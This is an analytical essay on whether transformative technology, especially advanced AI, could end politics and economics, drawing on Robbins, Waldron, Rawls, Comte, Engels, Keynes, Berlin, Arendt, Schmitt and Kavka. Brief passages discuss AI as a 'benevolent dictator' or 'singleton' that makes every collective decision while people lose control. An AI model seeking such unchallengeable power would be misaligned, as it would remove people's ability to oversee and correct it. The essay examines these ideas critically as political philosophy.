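# Would transformative technology end politics and economics?

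## What the claim says and what politics and economics mean

Futurist writers have long suggested that technology could end politics and economics. They expect machines to produce so much, or reason so well, that people will have nothing left to economize or fight over. The technology would have to be transformative, meaning that it changes production and power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is now the usual candidate, but others include automation, nanotechnology and space settlement. Critics answer that politics arises because people want different things and have to live together, and that neither wealth nor intelligence obviously changes this.

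### The exchange of 2009

Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, published *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009) in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. Two decades of activism had persuaded him that argument would not win the public over to free markets. He therefore wanted libertarians to find "an escape from politics in all its forms", including ordinary social democracy as well as totalitarian rule. They would use technology to open new spaces online, at sea or in outer space.

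Thiel hedged this hope by warning against "technological utopianism", the belief that technology has a momentum of its own and will deliver freedom unaided. He thought the outcome of the "deadly race between politics and technology" was still open. He also wanted to leave only politics behind, not economics. The "machinery of freedom" he hoped somebody would build was meant to make the world safe for capitalism, so he expected property and trade to continue.

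Jamais Cascio, a futurist, answered within four months and called the end of politics a delusion. *The "End of Politics" Delusion* (2009), a post by the blogger Isegoria, quotes the core of his argument in order to dispute it. Cascio argued that politics is what happens in "a group of people with differential goals and a persistent relationship". Even small groups have it, because their members support or oppose decisions, hold unequal power and must decide how to use limited resources. On his account, parties and ideologies organize politics among large numbers of people, and abolishing them would not end it. Ending politics would require eliminating either lasting relationships or differing goals. Cascio noted that few of the people who talked of escape wanted to live as hermits, and concluded that they were really hoping for a world where everyone agreed with them.

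Cascio listed five versions of the hope: greater intelligence, rule by a friendly AI, post-scarcity, a move off-world, and re-engineered brains. These would affect different parts of his definition. Greater intelligence and re-engineered brains would affect the differences in people's goals, while a move off-world would affect the relationship between them. Post-scarcity would leave both as they were but remove one large subject of dispute. Rule by a friendly AI, meaning a machine reliably well disposed towards people, would also leave both as they were, but the AI would make the decisions instead of people.

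Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, replied that politics would change beyond recognition but not vanish. In saying so, he conceded Cascio's main point and shifted the argument to how much would change, and for whom.

### What counts as politics

Isegoria objected that Cascio had defined politics too broadly. People in a market also have differing goals, and a contract is a persistent relationship, yet a sale is not a political event. The blogger defined politics more narrowly, as what happens when shifting coalitions compete for power over resources they do not own. A market, by contrast, consists of voluntary trades between clear owners.

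The objection has some force. Two firms with a ten-year supply contract meet both of Cascio's conditions and may never do anything political. His wording omits that politics involves a matter people have to settle jointly, with a result that binds those who would have chosen otherwise. Isegoria came close to giving an example by conceding that property rights are hard to define without overlaps, and that people often resort to politics as a result. Somebody has to decide who owns what before voluntary trade can begin, and that decision then binds owners and non-owners alike.

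The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defined the "circumstances of politics" in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), as quoted in Erman and Möller's *What is Distinctive of Political Normativity*. The members of a group feel a need for a common framework, decision or course of action, but they disagree about what it should be. Their disagreement would not matter if they felt no such need, and politics as we know it would not exist if they agreed.

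Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, points out that people can agree to disagree about a theory of justice but not about what they should do together. He thinks the need for joint action is the more fundamental of Waldron's two circumstances of politics. He also separates disagreement from conflict. Two people who each intend to take the last biscuit are in conflict, but they disagree only if each thinks he ought to have it or has a right to it. This distinction matters for any argument from abundance, because more biscuits would end the conflict, and probably the disagreement about rights as well, but abundance would not settle whether the law should permit assisted dying.

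Combining Cascio's conditions with Waldron's gives a workable definition of politics as what happens when agents with different goals have a lasting relationship and must settle matters that bind them all. The definition is still broad. Latham-Gambi objects that Waldron's own wording would cover a cricket team arguing over its batting order, and he reserves the word "political" for disagreements about public affairs. A broad definition also helps the sceptic, because if arguments over batting orders count, politics is very hard to abolish, and the sceptic can win without showing anything about states, parties or police.

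A fair reading of the claim that politics could end has to consider what its believers mean by politics. In a note that Cato Unbound later added to his essay, Thiel described politics as "interfering with other people's lives without their consent". The Freeman's *The End of Politics* (2014) treated it as a humane way to fight over the control of hierarchy, a necessary phase that an "Age of Connection" was already replacing. Politics in either sense could end while people still disagreed and made decisions together, as long as they did so by unanimous contract or in networks without a hierarchy.

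However, Thiel's definition is closer to the wide one than it looks. Whenever a group needs a single rule and its members disagree about what it should be, some of them end up living under a rule they rejected, which is interference without consent. The two definitions differ where dissenters can leave, or where the group can let each member go his own way. Much of the dispute between Thiel and Cascio is about how common such cases are.

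Waldron used the circumstances of politics both to define the subject and to argue that majority voting is the legitimate way to decide. Erman and Möller object that this argument fails on either of two readings. If the circumstances are strong enough to yield majority voting, they already contain contested ideas of fairness and equality, which a critic can reject. If they amount only to a need for common action and persistent disagreement, they are compatible with nearly every political principle. This objection counts against Waldron's case for majority voting, but the question of whether politics will last depends only on the weaker reading. We can ask whether people will still need common decisions and disagree about them without first settling how those decisions should be made.

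### What counts as an economy

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) described economics as the study of human conduct "as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Ends are what people want, and means are what they use to get it. Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, writes that Robbins's definition is still the most widely used.

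Robbins's definition replaced an older one, which most English-speaking economists of the time accepted and which made economics the study of the causes of material welfare. Under the older definition, machines that met every material want would end economics almost automatically. Robbins rejected that definition for reasons unrelated to machines. He argued that the same theory explains the wages of an orchestra and a sewage collector, although music has no bearing on material welfare. He also argued that a person who divides the day between material and immaterial pursuits makes an economic choice, because the day has only twenty-four hours.

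On his account, people have to economize only when three conditions hold: they have various ends, they lack the time and means to achieve all of them, and they can put that time and those means to more than one use. He tested these conditions by considering cases where one is missing. A person with two aims and ample time and means for both has nothing to economize. The manna that fell from heaven may have been scarce, but if the Israelites could neither trade it nor store it, they had no choice to make about it. Air is a "free" good because it is so plentiful that people give up nothing else to breathe it.

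Robbins thus allowed that scarcity could in principle be absent, and he could even conceive of creatures with ends so limited that every good would be free to them. Later economists ruled this out, perhaps without noticing. Schmidt, in *The scarcity definition of economics revisited*, traces how the definition turned into a formula about "scarce resources and unlimited human wants". If wants are unlimited by definition, no technology can end scarcity. Under Robbins's original wording, whether people want more than they have is a question of fact.

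Robbins thought that it nearly always does. He gave the scarcity of a person's own time and of other people's services as much weight as the scarcity of materials. Abundance, meaning enough production to meet ordinary material wants at negligible cost, would therefore remove much of what is scarce, but time and services would remain scarce unless medicine could give people more time and machines could replace the services.

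Scarcity is also distinct from the institutions people currently use to deal with it. Robbins called exchange "a technical incident", subsidiary to the main fact of scarcity, and gave examples of people economizing without exchange. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, must choose between digging potatoes and resting. The executive of a communist society must decide how to divide labour between bread and circuses without market prices for the means of production. The head of a patriarchal estate outside the money economy allocates work by his own valuations.

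Markets, money and wage labour can also disappear separately. Wages, strictly, are what people earn by working for an employer at agreed rates. If machines did all the work, wages would disappear, but the owners of land and machines could still trade with one another. Barter is a market without money. A state that owned every factory could pay wages in money without having a market in factories. Forecasts of "the end of economics" are often forecasts that jobs or money will end. Either would be an enormous change, but people could lose both and still have to choose between uses of scarce things. If scarcity ended, however, markets, money and wage labour would lose their function, though people might keep them out of habit or for fun.

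### How scarcity and disagreement are connected

Philosophers have long treated scarcity and disagreement as parts of one situation. David Hume, in the eighteenth century, and John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1999), both described the "circumstances of justice", the normal conditions under which human cooperation is both possible and necessary. Rawls says that he adds nothing essential to Hume. In Rawls's account, many people share a territory and are similar enough in strength and intelligence that no one can dominate the rest. Resources are moderately scarce, so people need to cooperate, but the scarcity is not so severe that cooperation breaks down. People have different plans of life, so they make conflicting claims on resources, and they judge those claims with incomplete knowledge and considerable bias. Hume emphasized limited generosity. As Latham-Gambi recounts, he thought people's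 natural concern for one another was too weak to sustain the trust a large society needs, so such a society has to rely on rules of justice where friends can rely on affection.

Rawls argues that without these circumstances there is no occasion for justice, just as there is no occasion for physical courage where nothing threatens life or limb. Abundance could remove the occasion for justice, because where there is more than enough of everything, the idea of a fair share does not apply and rules for dividing things up have no use.

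Waldron modelled his circumstances of politics on this account but did not include scarcity among them. This separates the two halves of the claim, because abundance might make rules of fair division unnecessary and still leave people needing a common decision on which they disagree. Rawls's remarks about saints support the same point. An association of saints who agreed on a common ideal would have no disputes about justice, since each could settle any question by referring to the ideal. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin likewise held that agreement on ends leaves only technical questions. But the ideals of saints and heroes can also be irreconcilably opposed, and Rawls calls conflicts between them "the most tragic of all". Such conflicts can't be settled by offering the saints something in return, because they ask for nothing for themselves.

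The saints who agree still have an economy, because they have only so many hands and hours, and building a hospital means putting off the chapel. Crusoe is a plainer case, since he has an economy and nobody to have politics with. Conversely, a people with every material want satisfied, but with one law to make about assisted dying, would have politics and very little to economize. Perhaps even the law involves economizing, because Robbins's definition of economics is broad enough to include it. A single law cannot serve two opposed ends, so adopting it for one means giving up the other. On that reading, scarcity could not disappear completely while people with opposed ends still shared their laws.

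Ending the economy, then, requires removing scarcity, and ending politics requires removing disagreement or the need for joint decisions. Evidence that machines will make goods cheap supports the economic half of the claim, but it supports the political half only to the extent that political disputes are about who gets how much. Some plainly are, and abundance should calm those. Evidence that people would agree if they knew more supports the political half but not the economic half, since even Crusoe, with no one to disagree with, has a limited supply of potatoes.

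### Three senses of "end"

The word "end" also covers several predictions. Politics or the economy might disappear, shrink to a smaller part of life, or continue with a different subject. The 2014 Freeman article predicted that politics would disappear and that future generations would look back on it as a stage they had outgrown. Thiel's phrase about politics "in all its forms" sounds just as absolute, but the editors of Cato Unbound summarized his aim as technology that would "minimize its reach", which means shrinking politics. Anissimov's politics beyond recognition would continue with a different subject. The economy shrinks when a good becomes as plentiful as air and drops out of economic life, and its subject changes if people then spend the time they have saved competing for something else.

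These predictions need very different amounts of proof. Disappearance is a universal claim, so a single lasting matter on which people disagreed and had to decide together would refute it. Shrinkage is a matter of degree, and anyone who predicts it has to show that new disputes will not replace the old ones. A change of subject is compatible with everything Cascio said. *"The Future" Is Not Beyond Left and Right* (2009), a post on the blog Amor Mundi, suggests that talk of disappearance usually conceals something less novel. It reports that every person the blogger had heard claim to be beyond left and right held views that fitted the old terms completely, with democracy, consent and equity on one side and incumbency, authority and hierarchy on the other. This is one blogger's experience of other people's rhetoric, and it proves nothing about future societies. But it is a reason to ask of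 any proposal for a world after politics who would make the decisions and whether the people bound by them could refuse.

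## The case that technology ends politics and economics

The hope of replacing politics with expert management is about two hundred years old and grew out of the French Revolution. Henri de Saint-Simon, a French social theorist who lived through the revolution, thought government wasted much of a nation's strength, because a minority spent its energy ruling the majority and the majority spent much of its own resisting. He expected far greater prosperity if people stopped commanding one another and turned their combined effort on nature. Society would then have one purpose, to satisfy human needs through science, the arts and industry, and educated people could demonstrate the right answer to every question about how to do it. Government would give orders only to keep the peace, and citizens could share most of that work among themselves.

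Later writers condensed this into the formula that the administration of things will replace the government of persons. They credited it to Saint-Simon, but Kafka's *The Administration of Things* traces it to Saint-Simon's disciple Auguste Comte, who wrote in an 1822 essay that "the government of things replaces that of men". A 1789 plan for the city of Paris had already listed governing people and administering things side by side among the city's duties, and Comte added the idea that administering things could replace governing people.

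Comte expected knowledge to bring this about. He wanted to abolish arbitrary power, and he thought a sovereign people could be as arbitrary as a king. Scientists would discover the laws by which societies develop, which would prescribe what political action was possible in each era. Industrialists would then rebuild institutions to fit those laws. Comte argued that nobody is insane enough to knowingly revolt against the nature of things, so resistance would stop once people understood it. As Kafka reads him, the "things" that would govern included customs, circumstances and facts as well as material objects.

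### Engels and Lenin on the end of the state

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, took over the formula in the 1870s but proposed a different mechanism. In *Anti-Dühring*, he traced the state to low productivity. As long as a society produces barely more than it needs to survive, nearly everyone has to work nearly all the time. A small class escapes this labour and looks after common business such as law, science and government. It uses its position to exploit the rest, and it needs an organized force, the state, to hold them down. The state belonged to slave-owners in antiquity, to feudal lords in the Middle Ages and to the owners of capital in Engels's day.

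Engels believed that modern industry had removed the original cause. Factories could already provide everyone with a sufficient and growing livelihood, but private ownership prevented it. Firms produced without a common plan, and about every ten years they made more than they could sell, so goods piled up while workers went hungry. The workers would therefore seize the state and turn the means of production into public property. This takeover would be the state's first act as the representative of the whole of society, and also its last independent act. Once there was no class left to hold down, the state's interventions would become unnecessary in one field after another, until it died out without anyone abolishing it. People would still administer things and direct production.

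Much of the existing economy would end as well. Engels expected society to stop producing for sale and to regulate output by a definite plan, according to the needs of the community and of each individual. That would end markets and wage labour. The planners would still have an economy in Robbins's sense as long as anything was scarce, but Engels also predicted a "practically unlimited increase of production", so scarcity would force fewer and fewer choices on them.

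In *The State and Revolution* (1917), Lenin followed Marx in dividing communism into two phases. In the lower phase, society owns the means of production, and each worker receives a certificate for the work done. After deductions for things like schools, hospitals and investment, the worker exchanges the certificate for a matching quantity of goods. Lenin admitted that this was unfair, since a worker with many children would get no more for the same work than a worker with none. He also thought that someone must enforce the rule for rationing goods, so the state survives into this phase even though the capitalists have gone.

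Two changes make enforcement unnecessary in the higher phase. Labour becomes so productive that society no longer has to measure anyone's share, and each person takes freely according to need. People also grow used to observing the elementary rules of living together. Lenin relied on habit because he thought exploitation, want and poverty were the main cause of crime and disorder. Some individuals would still misbehave, but bystanders would stop them as a crowd now breaks up a scuffle. Democracy would wither away too, since Lenin regarded it as a form of the state and therefore an organized use of force.

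He thought that everyone could take over administration because capitalism had already made it simple. Keeping track of labour and goods took only recording, basic arithmetic and writing receipts, which any literate person could manage. Once everybody did this work, no separate body of rulers would be left. Engineers and agronomists would keep their jobs but take their orders from the workers. Kafka points out that this differs sharply from the view of Comte, who wanted to leave administration to experts.

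Lenin gave no date for any of this and said that it presupposed people unlike "the present ordinary run". Stalin argued in 1939 that Engels's formula also assumed a worldwide victory of socialism, because a socialist country with hostile neighbours would still need an army and spies. The historian Isaac Deutscher illustrated what would remain with an image he credited to Trotsky, in which a policeman can use his baton to disperse strikers or to direct traffic, and only the second use would survive.

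### Technocracy and Keynes

The American Technocracy movement of the 1930s revived the idea of rule by experts but left out the class struggle. It became briefly famous in the winter of 1932–33, at the bottom of the Depression, when Howard Scott and a group of engineers at Columbia University announced that machines had made the "price system" obsolete. This was their term for any economy that distributes goods by selling them. They argued that goods have a price only while they are scarce, so an industry that can produce plenty must either restrict its output or fail to sell it. They saw evidence of this in the factories that stood idle while millions were out of work.

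Scott and the geophysicist M. King Hubbert, who set up Technocracy Inc. in 1933, proposed energy as the unit of account. Engineers would work out how much energy it took to make and deliver each good. Every adult would receive an equal allowance of energy certificates and could spend them on anything at its energy cost, but could not save, lend or give them away. These resembled Lenin's labour certificates, except that the allowance did not depend on hours worked. People who had risen through the ranks of each industry would run it, and the heads of the industries would together govern North America without parties or elections. The plan would have abolished money, prices, wages and elected politicians but kept the accounting, since an energy cost still measures what people give up when they choose one good over another.

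During the same slump, the British economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930) that the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, was not the permanent problem of the human race. Capital and technical skill had long been growing at compound rates. If that continued, he expected the standard of living in advanced countries to be four to eight times as high within a hundred years.

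Keynes answered the objection that human wants have no limit by dividing needs into two kinds. Absolute needs, such as the need for food, are those we feel whatever other people's situation. Relative needs are those we feel only because satisfying them would raise us above others. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought absolute needs could be met, perhaps quite soon, in the sense that people would prefer to devote any further effort to non-economic ends. He meant only this by solving the economic problem, so his claim does not require people to stop wanting to outdo each other.

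*The End of History?* (Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar, 2024) lists four things that Keynes thought would govern the speed of the change: population control, the avoidance of wars and civil unrest, the use of science where it is suited to the task, and the rate of capital accumulation, which he expected to follow if the other three went well. Keynes predicted that people would still work about fifteen hours a week, so the economy would shrink to a small part of life. He also thought abundance depended on political peace, whereas Engels and Lenin had thought abundance must come first.

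### From the Up-Wingers to the AI companies

In the 1970s the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, later known as FM-2030, applied the idea to the whole division between left and right. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, quotes his 1973 manifesto, which accused both sides of being resigned to humanity's basic predicament and trying only to improve life within it. Esfandiary's party, the "Up-Wingers", would accept "no human predicament as permanent". In his view, left and right could stop arguing about how to live within limits once technology had removed them. Thomas, who opposes the movement, similarly describes its central belief as the idea that technology offers a way out of all kinds of political and ethical disputes.

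The current version gives this task to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human mind. Economists traditionally say that an economy must settle what to produce, how to produce it and for whom. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such an AI could settle the first two, assuming it balanced efficiency against fairness for society as a whole. The central remaining problem would be distribution. They also discuss a scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark in which the AI acts as a "benevolent dictator" that looks after the needs of the entire civilization, and people are safe but no longer in control.

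People who build and finance AI now make parts of this case in public, mostly the economic parts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was within reach, and that both intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s. He added that with these two and good governance, people could in theory have anything else, so he assumes that someone will still govern. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in August 2025 that AI could bring a world of abundance in which one person's gain need not be another's loss. He described fair distribution as a political question, which implies that politics would continue in such a world.

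The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, said in a podcast interview in 2025 that the need to work would disappear by 2040, although people would still work at things they enjoyed. That would end the need for wage labour, but not necessarily property or trade. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made a larger claim at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington on 19 November 2025. He predicted that work would be optional in perhaps ten or twenty years, much as growing vegetables is optional when you can buy them in a shop, and that money would at some point become irrelevant. He also said that electricity and mass would still be constraints. If so, people would still have to choose how to use them, so Musk was predicting the end of money rather than the end of the economy.

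In January 2026, on Peter Diamandis's podcast Moonshots, Musk told listeners not to worry about saving for retirement, because in ten or twenty years it would not matter. This goes beyond the claim about currency, because saving becomes pointless only if people will have plenty later whether or not they save now. But in these statements, no executive or investor predicts an end to politics.

### Four separate arguments

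Over these two centuries, people have given four reasons for expecting politics or the economy to end. Each has its own premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

The argument from abundance assumes that people fight mainly over who gets what, and that machines can produce so much that one person's share no longer limits anyone else's. If both are true, people have nothing left to fight over. The assumption about machines is enough to end the economy, or at least the large part of it that serves absolute needs, if those needs have a limit. Ending politics also requires the assumption about fighting. Engels argued for it by tracing the state to class rule, and class rule to insufficient production. The nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler makes a milder claim, that abundance makes cooperation more beneficial than conflict.

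Comte's argument from superior reason would work in a poor society as well as a rich one. He assumed that the questions a society has to decide have correct answers, that sufficient intelligence can find them, and that people will accept them once they see the proof. There would then be nothing left to vote on. These assumptions are most plausible for questions about means, such as which of two dams will hold. For the argument to cover disputes about ends, people would also have to want the same things if they knew more. "Coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to have AI act on what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, depends on enough of this agreement. If the argument is right, politics would end even on the broad definition, because the disagreement would be gone. The economy would not end, since people who agree on everything, like Rawls's saints, still have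 limited means.

According to one argument, a single competent decider could end politics even if people went on disagreeing. This agency would make every collective decision, make it better than any parliament could, and have no rival strong enough to overturn it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with one such agency at the top a "singleton". Nobody would have a reason to form a party or plan a coup, since neither could change the outcome. Those who welcome this prospect also assume that the agency cares about the people it governs.

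Politics in Isegoria's narrow sense, in which shifting coalitions compete for power, would end. Whether politics in the broad sense would end is less clear, because people would still live under common rules and disagree about them but would no longer decide what the rules are. The decider could do without markets and money, but it would still have to economize, as the executive of Robbins's communist society does.

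Technology could remove the parties to a dispute by separating them or by altering their minds. Thiel hoped for separation. If groups can settle at sea or in space, support themselves there and keep others from following, then people who disagree can part, and no single rule has to bind them all. This would end politics between the groups, and also within them if the members of each group agree, but every settlement would still have an economy.

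If people could edit their own desires, and edited them to match, their goals would no longer conflict. Editing could also end the economy, by reducing what people want instead of increasing what they have. People would then become the easily satisfied creatures that Robbins imagined.

The argument from abundance addresses the economy and the argument from superior reason addresses politics, and neither relies on the other arguments. The argument from altered minds could in principle address both. The argument from distance depends on abundance, because a colony that has to import its food and spare parts cannot break off relations with its suppliers. A single decider could hold power by force alone, but to decide well it would need the superior reason that Comte's argument assumes.

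The arguments can also support one another. Abundance would settle disputes over who gets what, and better reasoning would settle disputes caused by ignorance or error. People who still disagreed could move apart or choose to change, and a trusted decision-maker could handle whatever they still had to share. No single argument then has to cover every dispute, and a critic has to name a dispute that would survive all four.

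## The case that plural ends keep politics going

Disputes about ultimate aims are the ones most often expected to survive transformative technology. Sceptics say that people have plural ends, meaning aims that differ between people, or conflict within one person, and cannot all be fully realized together. They say neither wealth nor better reasoning would change this. They conclude that such people will have politics as long as they share laws and territory. Anyone who expects politics to end can dispute any of these steps, and different writers have defended different steps.

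### Aristotle and Madison

Aristotle defended plurality against Plato's *Republic* in the second book of his *Politics*. Plato's Socrates wanted the city to be as unified as possible. Its guardians were to hold property, wives and children in common, so that all of them would call the same things "mine". Aristotle replied that a city is by nature a plurality. If it grew ever more unified, it would stop being a city and become first a household, then a single person.

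Aristotle was thinking chiefly of people who do different work and supply one another's needs. The sceptic needs people to have different ends as well, but people with different jobs can serve the same end, and Aristotle thought that citizens did share one, the good life. Machines that let every household supply itself would also weaken mutual need as a reason for living in a city.

Aristotle had a better argument against Phaleas of Chalcedon, who proposed to prevent civil strife by equalizing property. Aristotle answered that people also quarrel over honour, and that the greatest crimes come from excess rather than need. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, he writes, "Men do not become tyrants in order that they may not suffer cold." On this view, a society could feed and house everyone and still have to deal with ambition.

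James Madison, one of the framers of the American constitution, argued in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787) that people will form different opinions as long as their reason is fallible and they are free to use it. In his view, a government could remove the causes of faction only by destroying liberty or by giving every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests. He thought the first would be worse than faction itself and the second was impracticable, so he proposed to control the effects of faction through a large republic with elected representatives.

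Opponents could use two parts of Madison's argument against him. He called the unequal distribution of property the most common and durable source of faction, so abundance might remove the largest part of the problem. He also blamed the fallibility of reason, which a far more intelligent adviser might reduce. But he observed that people without a substantial quarrel will fight over frivolous distinctions, which suggests that if one subject of dispute is removed, people may just find another.

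### Berlin's argument

Isaiah Berlin's version of the argument does not depend on reason being fallible. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, Berlin (1969) began by conceding that if people agreed about the ends of life, only questions of means would remain, and "experts or machines" could settle those like arguments between engineers or doctors. He rejected the objection that even "saintly anarchists" with no conflict of ultimate purpose would have constitutional and legislative questions to debate. He concluded that those who expect the triumph of reason or a proletarian revolution to end politics must believe that all political and moral problems can become technological ones.

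According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, Berlin drew a related distinction in his account of philosophy, between questions that have an accepted method of solution and questions that have none. Someone who doesn't know the cube root of 729 can still find out how to calculate it, but people who ask what the purpose of human life is disagree even about what would count as finding out. Once people have settled on an end, questions about means are usually of the first kind.

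In the lecture's last section, Berlin argued that people will not reach this agreement. He attacked the old belief that all genuine values must in the end be compatible. He thought nothing guaranteed this in advance, so we have to rely on experience, in which we face choices between equally ultimate ends and must sacrifice some to realize others. Justice can conflict with generosity, for example, and public loyalties with private ones. He reasoned that if ends are many and not all compatible in principle, the possibility of conflict can never wholly disappear from human life, "either personal or social". He held that this would be true even among wholly good and rational people with perfectly clear ideas. Comte's remedy of teaching people the truth would therefore fail, because their conflict would not rest on a mistake.

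The argument rests on two claims. The first is that some ends are incompatible, so nobody can fully realize them all. The second is that some are incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures them. People who faced incompatible ends but accepted a common scale could ask a machine to calculate the best compromise. Berlin rejected that prospect when he denied that a slide rule could, even in principle, make moral decisions. Much of his case against rule by experts therefore depends on incommensurability, which is harder to establish than incompatibility.

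Berlin supports both claims with examples, some weaker than others. He cites a Russian radical's remark that in some situations boots are worth more than the works of Shakespeare, but that choice comes from poverty, and a richer society can have both. He also quotes the saying that freedom for the pike is death for the minnows, a conflict that greater wealth would not remove. Berlin called the belief in a single harmonizing formula "demonstrably false", which goes further than his argument does. Experience gives no reason to expect harmony, but it does not prove harmony impossible.

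His opening claim that agreement on ends would end politics also does not imply his conclusion that disagreement keeps politics going. That conclusion further depends on Waldron's other circumstance, the need for a common decision.

### Interests, values and divided minds

Ends can conflict in three ways, and technology would affect each differently. People have rival interests when they want something for themselves that they cannot all have, as when two villages both want the only new clinic. They have rival values when they disagree about what is right for everyone, as when the villagers argue over whether the clinic should offer abortions. A single person can also have conflicting values, like a judge who believes in both mercy and treating like cases alike.

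A second clinic would end a quarrel between two villages that each want one, but neither more clinics nor unselfishness would end the dispute over abortion. Nagel observes in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* that people in politics compete to put the state's coercive power behind the institutions they favour, and everyone then has to live under the result. He adds that their moral conceptions bring them into conflict as well as their personal interests, and that they disagree even about what an impartial morality requires. Two citizens who had given up every private advantage could therefore still oppose each other while both trying to act for everyone's benefit.

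The judge could face this difficulty even if she lived alone, so it is not in itself political. It matters to politics because two judges who hold the same values may weigh them differently and support different sentencing laws. So a survey might find that everyone believes in mercy and equal treatment but find no agreement about the law. An AI that tried to carry out the judge's wishes would have a similar problem, because she has no settled wish about how much of one value to give up for the other.

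Most real disputes involve both material interests and differing values. Heirs oppose an inheritance tax partly because they want the money, but citizens with nothing to inherit also disagree about what parents should be allowed to do for their children.

### Arendt, Crick and Schmitt

Three other twentieth-century writers also doubted that technology could take the place of politics, though they meant different things by the word.

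Hannah Arendt, a German-born political theorist, argued in *The Human Condition* (1958) that politics rests on plurality, the fact that "men, not Man, live on the earth". By plurality she meant mainly that each person is unlike anyone who has ever lived and can begin something nobody expected, rather than that people's wants conflict. Politics is the speech and action through which such people show one another who they are and build a common world. Plurality in this sense would survive any amount of wealth, but politics might not. Arendt feared that people who cared only about production and consumption would let administrators take over public life.

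She also left many questions to administrators. At a conference in Toronto in 1972, she said that whatever people can really figure out belongs to what Engels called the administration of things, and that public debate about it is phony. Her example was adequate housing. The novelist Mary McCarthy asked her what would be left for politics once such matters were removed. The question is hard to answer because people who agree that everyone should have a decent home still argue about where to build and whose street will change.

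*In Defence of Politics* (1962), by the British political scientist Bernard Crick, defines politics as conciliating differing interests within a unit of rule by giving them a share of power. Crick took from Aristotle the idea that a state contains many groups, and he treated politics as one way of keeping order among them. Tyrants instead keep order by crushing or ignoring most of the groups. Crick spent a chapter defending politics against the belief that society's important problems are all technical and that applied science can solve them. Engineers can work out how to reach a goal, but a divided society can't use their techniques to choose which goal to pursue.

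Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, denied that technology could provide neutral ground. In a 1929 lecture, "The Age of Neutralizations and Depoliticizations", he described how Europeans had repeatedly tried to escape conflict by moving to a subject they hoped would be neutral. Exhausted by wars over theology, they turned to metaphysics, then morality, then economics, and each time they ended up fighting over the new subject. By the twentieth century they hoped that technology would bring peace, because everyone could use it and its problems had objective solutions. Schmitt answered that technology is not neutral, precisely because every side can use it as a weapon, and its usefulness to everyone leaves open who will use it against whom.

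In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), Carl Schmitt defined the political by the distinction between friend and enemy, with killing as a real possibility. Any religious, moral or economic opposition becomes political once it is intense enough to divide people in this way. Politics could end on this definition, because a completely pacified world would have no politics, though Schmitt thought it might still have law, culture and entertainment. He said he did not know whether such a world would ever come, and he asked who would hold the frightening power of a worldwide economic and technical organization.

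Crick, Schmitt and Arendt mean different things by politics, so they do not independently confirm one conclusion. For Crick, civil war happens when politics fails, while for Schmitt the possibility of war makes a conflict political. Arendt would have found Crick's bargaining over interests too close to housekeeping. A world where people debated their common affairs peacefully would have politics according to Arendt and Crick but not according to Schmitt. A world under a single unchallengeable administrator might have no politics on any of the three accounts, even if its inhabitants still disagreed about everything. The three writers share the narrower point that a tool does not choose its own purpose, which leaves open whether people will keep choosing different purposes for it.

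### Whether angels would need a government

Berlin's concession about saintly anarchists has had critics. Madison wrote in *Federalist* No. 51 that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that honest reason produces differing opinions. Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, set out to refute the same idea, which he found in the Marxist expectation that the state will wither away and in the libertarian view that government exists only to stop people from violating rights.

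He used "government" to mean a part of society that claims a monopoly on legitimate coercion and is strong enough to keep it. His angels are morally blameless but not all-knowing, so they can disagree. They face what Rawls called the "burdens of judgment", the ordinary difficulties that lead reasonable people to different conclusions. Angels who accept the same principles may differ over how far a principle extends, what its terms mean or how it applies to a case. Because they take morality seriously, they also act on their conclusions, and some of those actions conflict.

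Some angels would compromise, including those whose main goal is to avoid a quarrel, but Kavka pointed out that a blameless person can value some other principle above agreement. Such an "uncompromiser" settles disputes only on his own terms, so he prevails whenever he meets a compromiser. If people tend to copy whatever works, or bring up newcomers to do so, as Kavka assumed, uncompromisers gradually take over.

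Kavka also considered whether angels could discipline one another. "Avengers", like the "grudgers" in Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, would cooperate with everyone except those who had previously cheated them. He thought that, over a very long time, the population might alternate between being dominated by avengers and by uncompromisers. "Guardians" would ostracize offenders even if they had not been victims themselves. Kavka cited a formal model in which third-party sanctions sustain cooperation, but noted that its creators called the assumptions quite restrictive.

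In his view, binding arbitration also requires a government. If obeying the arbitrator is voluntary, an angel will refuse to promise obedience, or break the promise, when something more important is at stake. If someone enforces the ruling, the angels have in effect set up a government. A government would help because each side could expect the other to keep its part of a settlement, and the threat of punishment would give even stubborn angels a reason to give way.

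Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, reply that Kavka's uncompromisers are not very angelic. Truly good people would stop being stubborn if they saw that it was forcing others to create a state. Honest disputes can be settled by gentler means than a state. If a neighbour's woodworking disturbs someone's nap, the napper can pay the neighbour to take up painting instead, and baseball players who cannot agree with their teams on a salary already use private arbitrators. A state might make matters worse, because the most zealous people would have the strongest reason to capture it. Brennan and Freiman also ask why these people, if they would accept losing an election, would not accept a vote held without a state.

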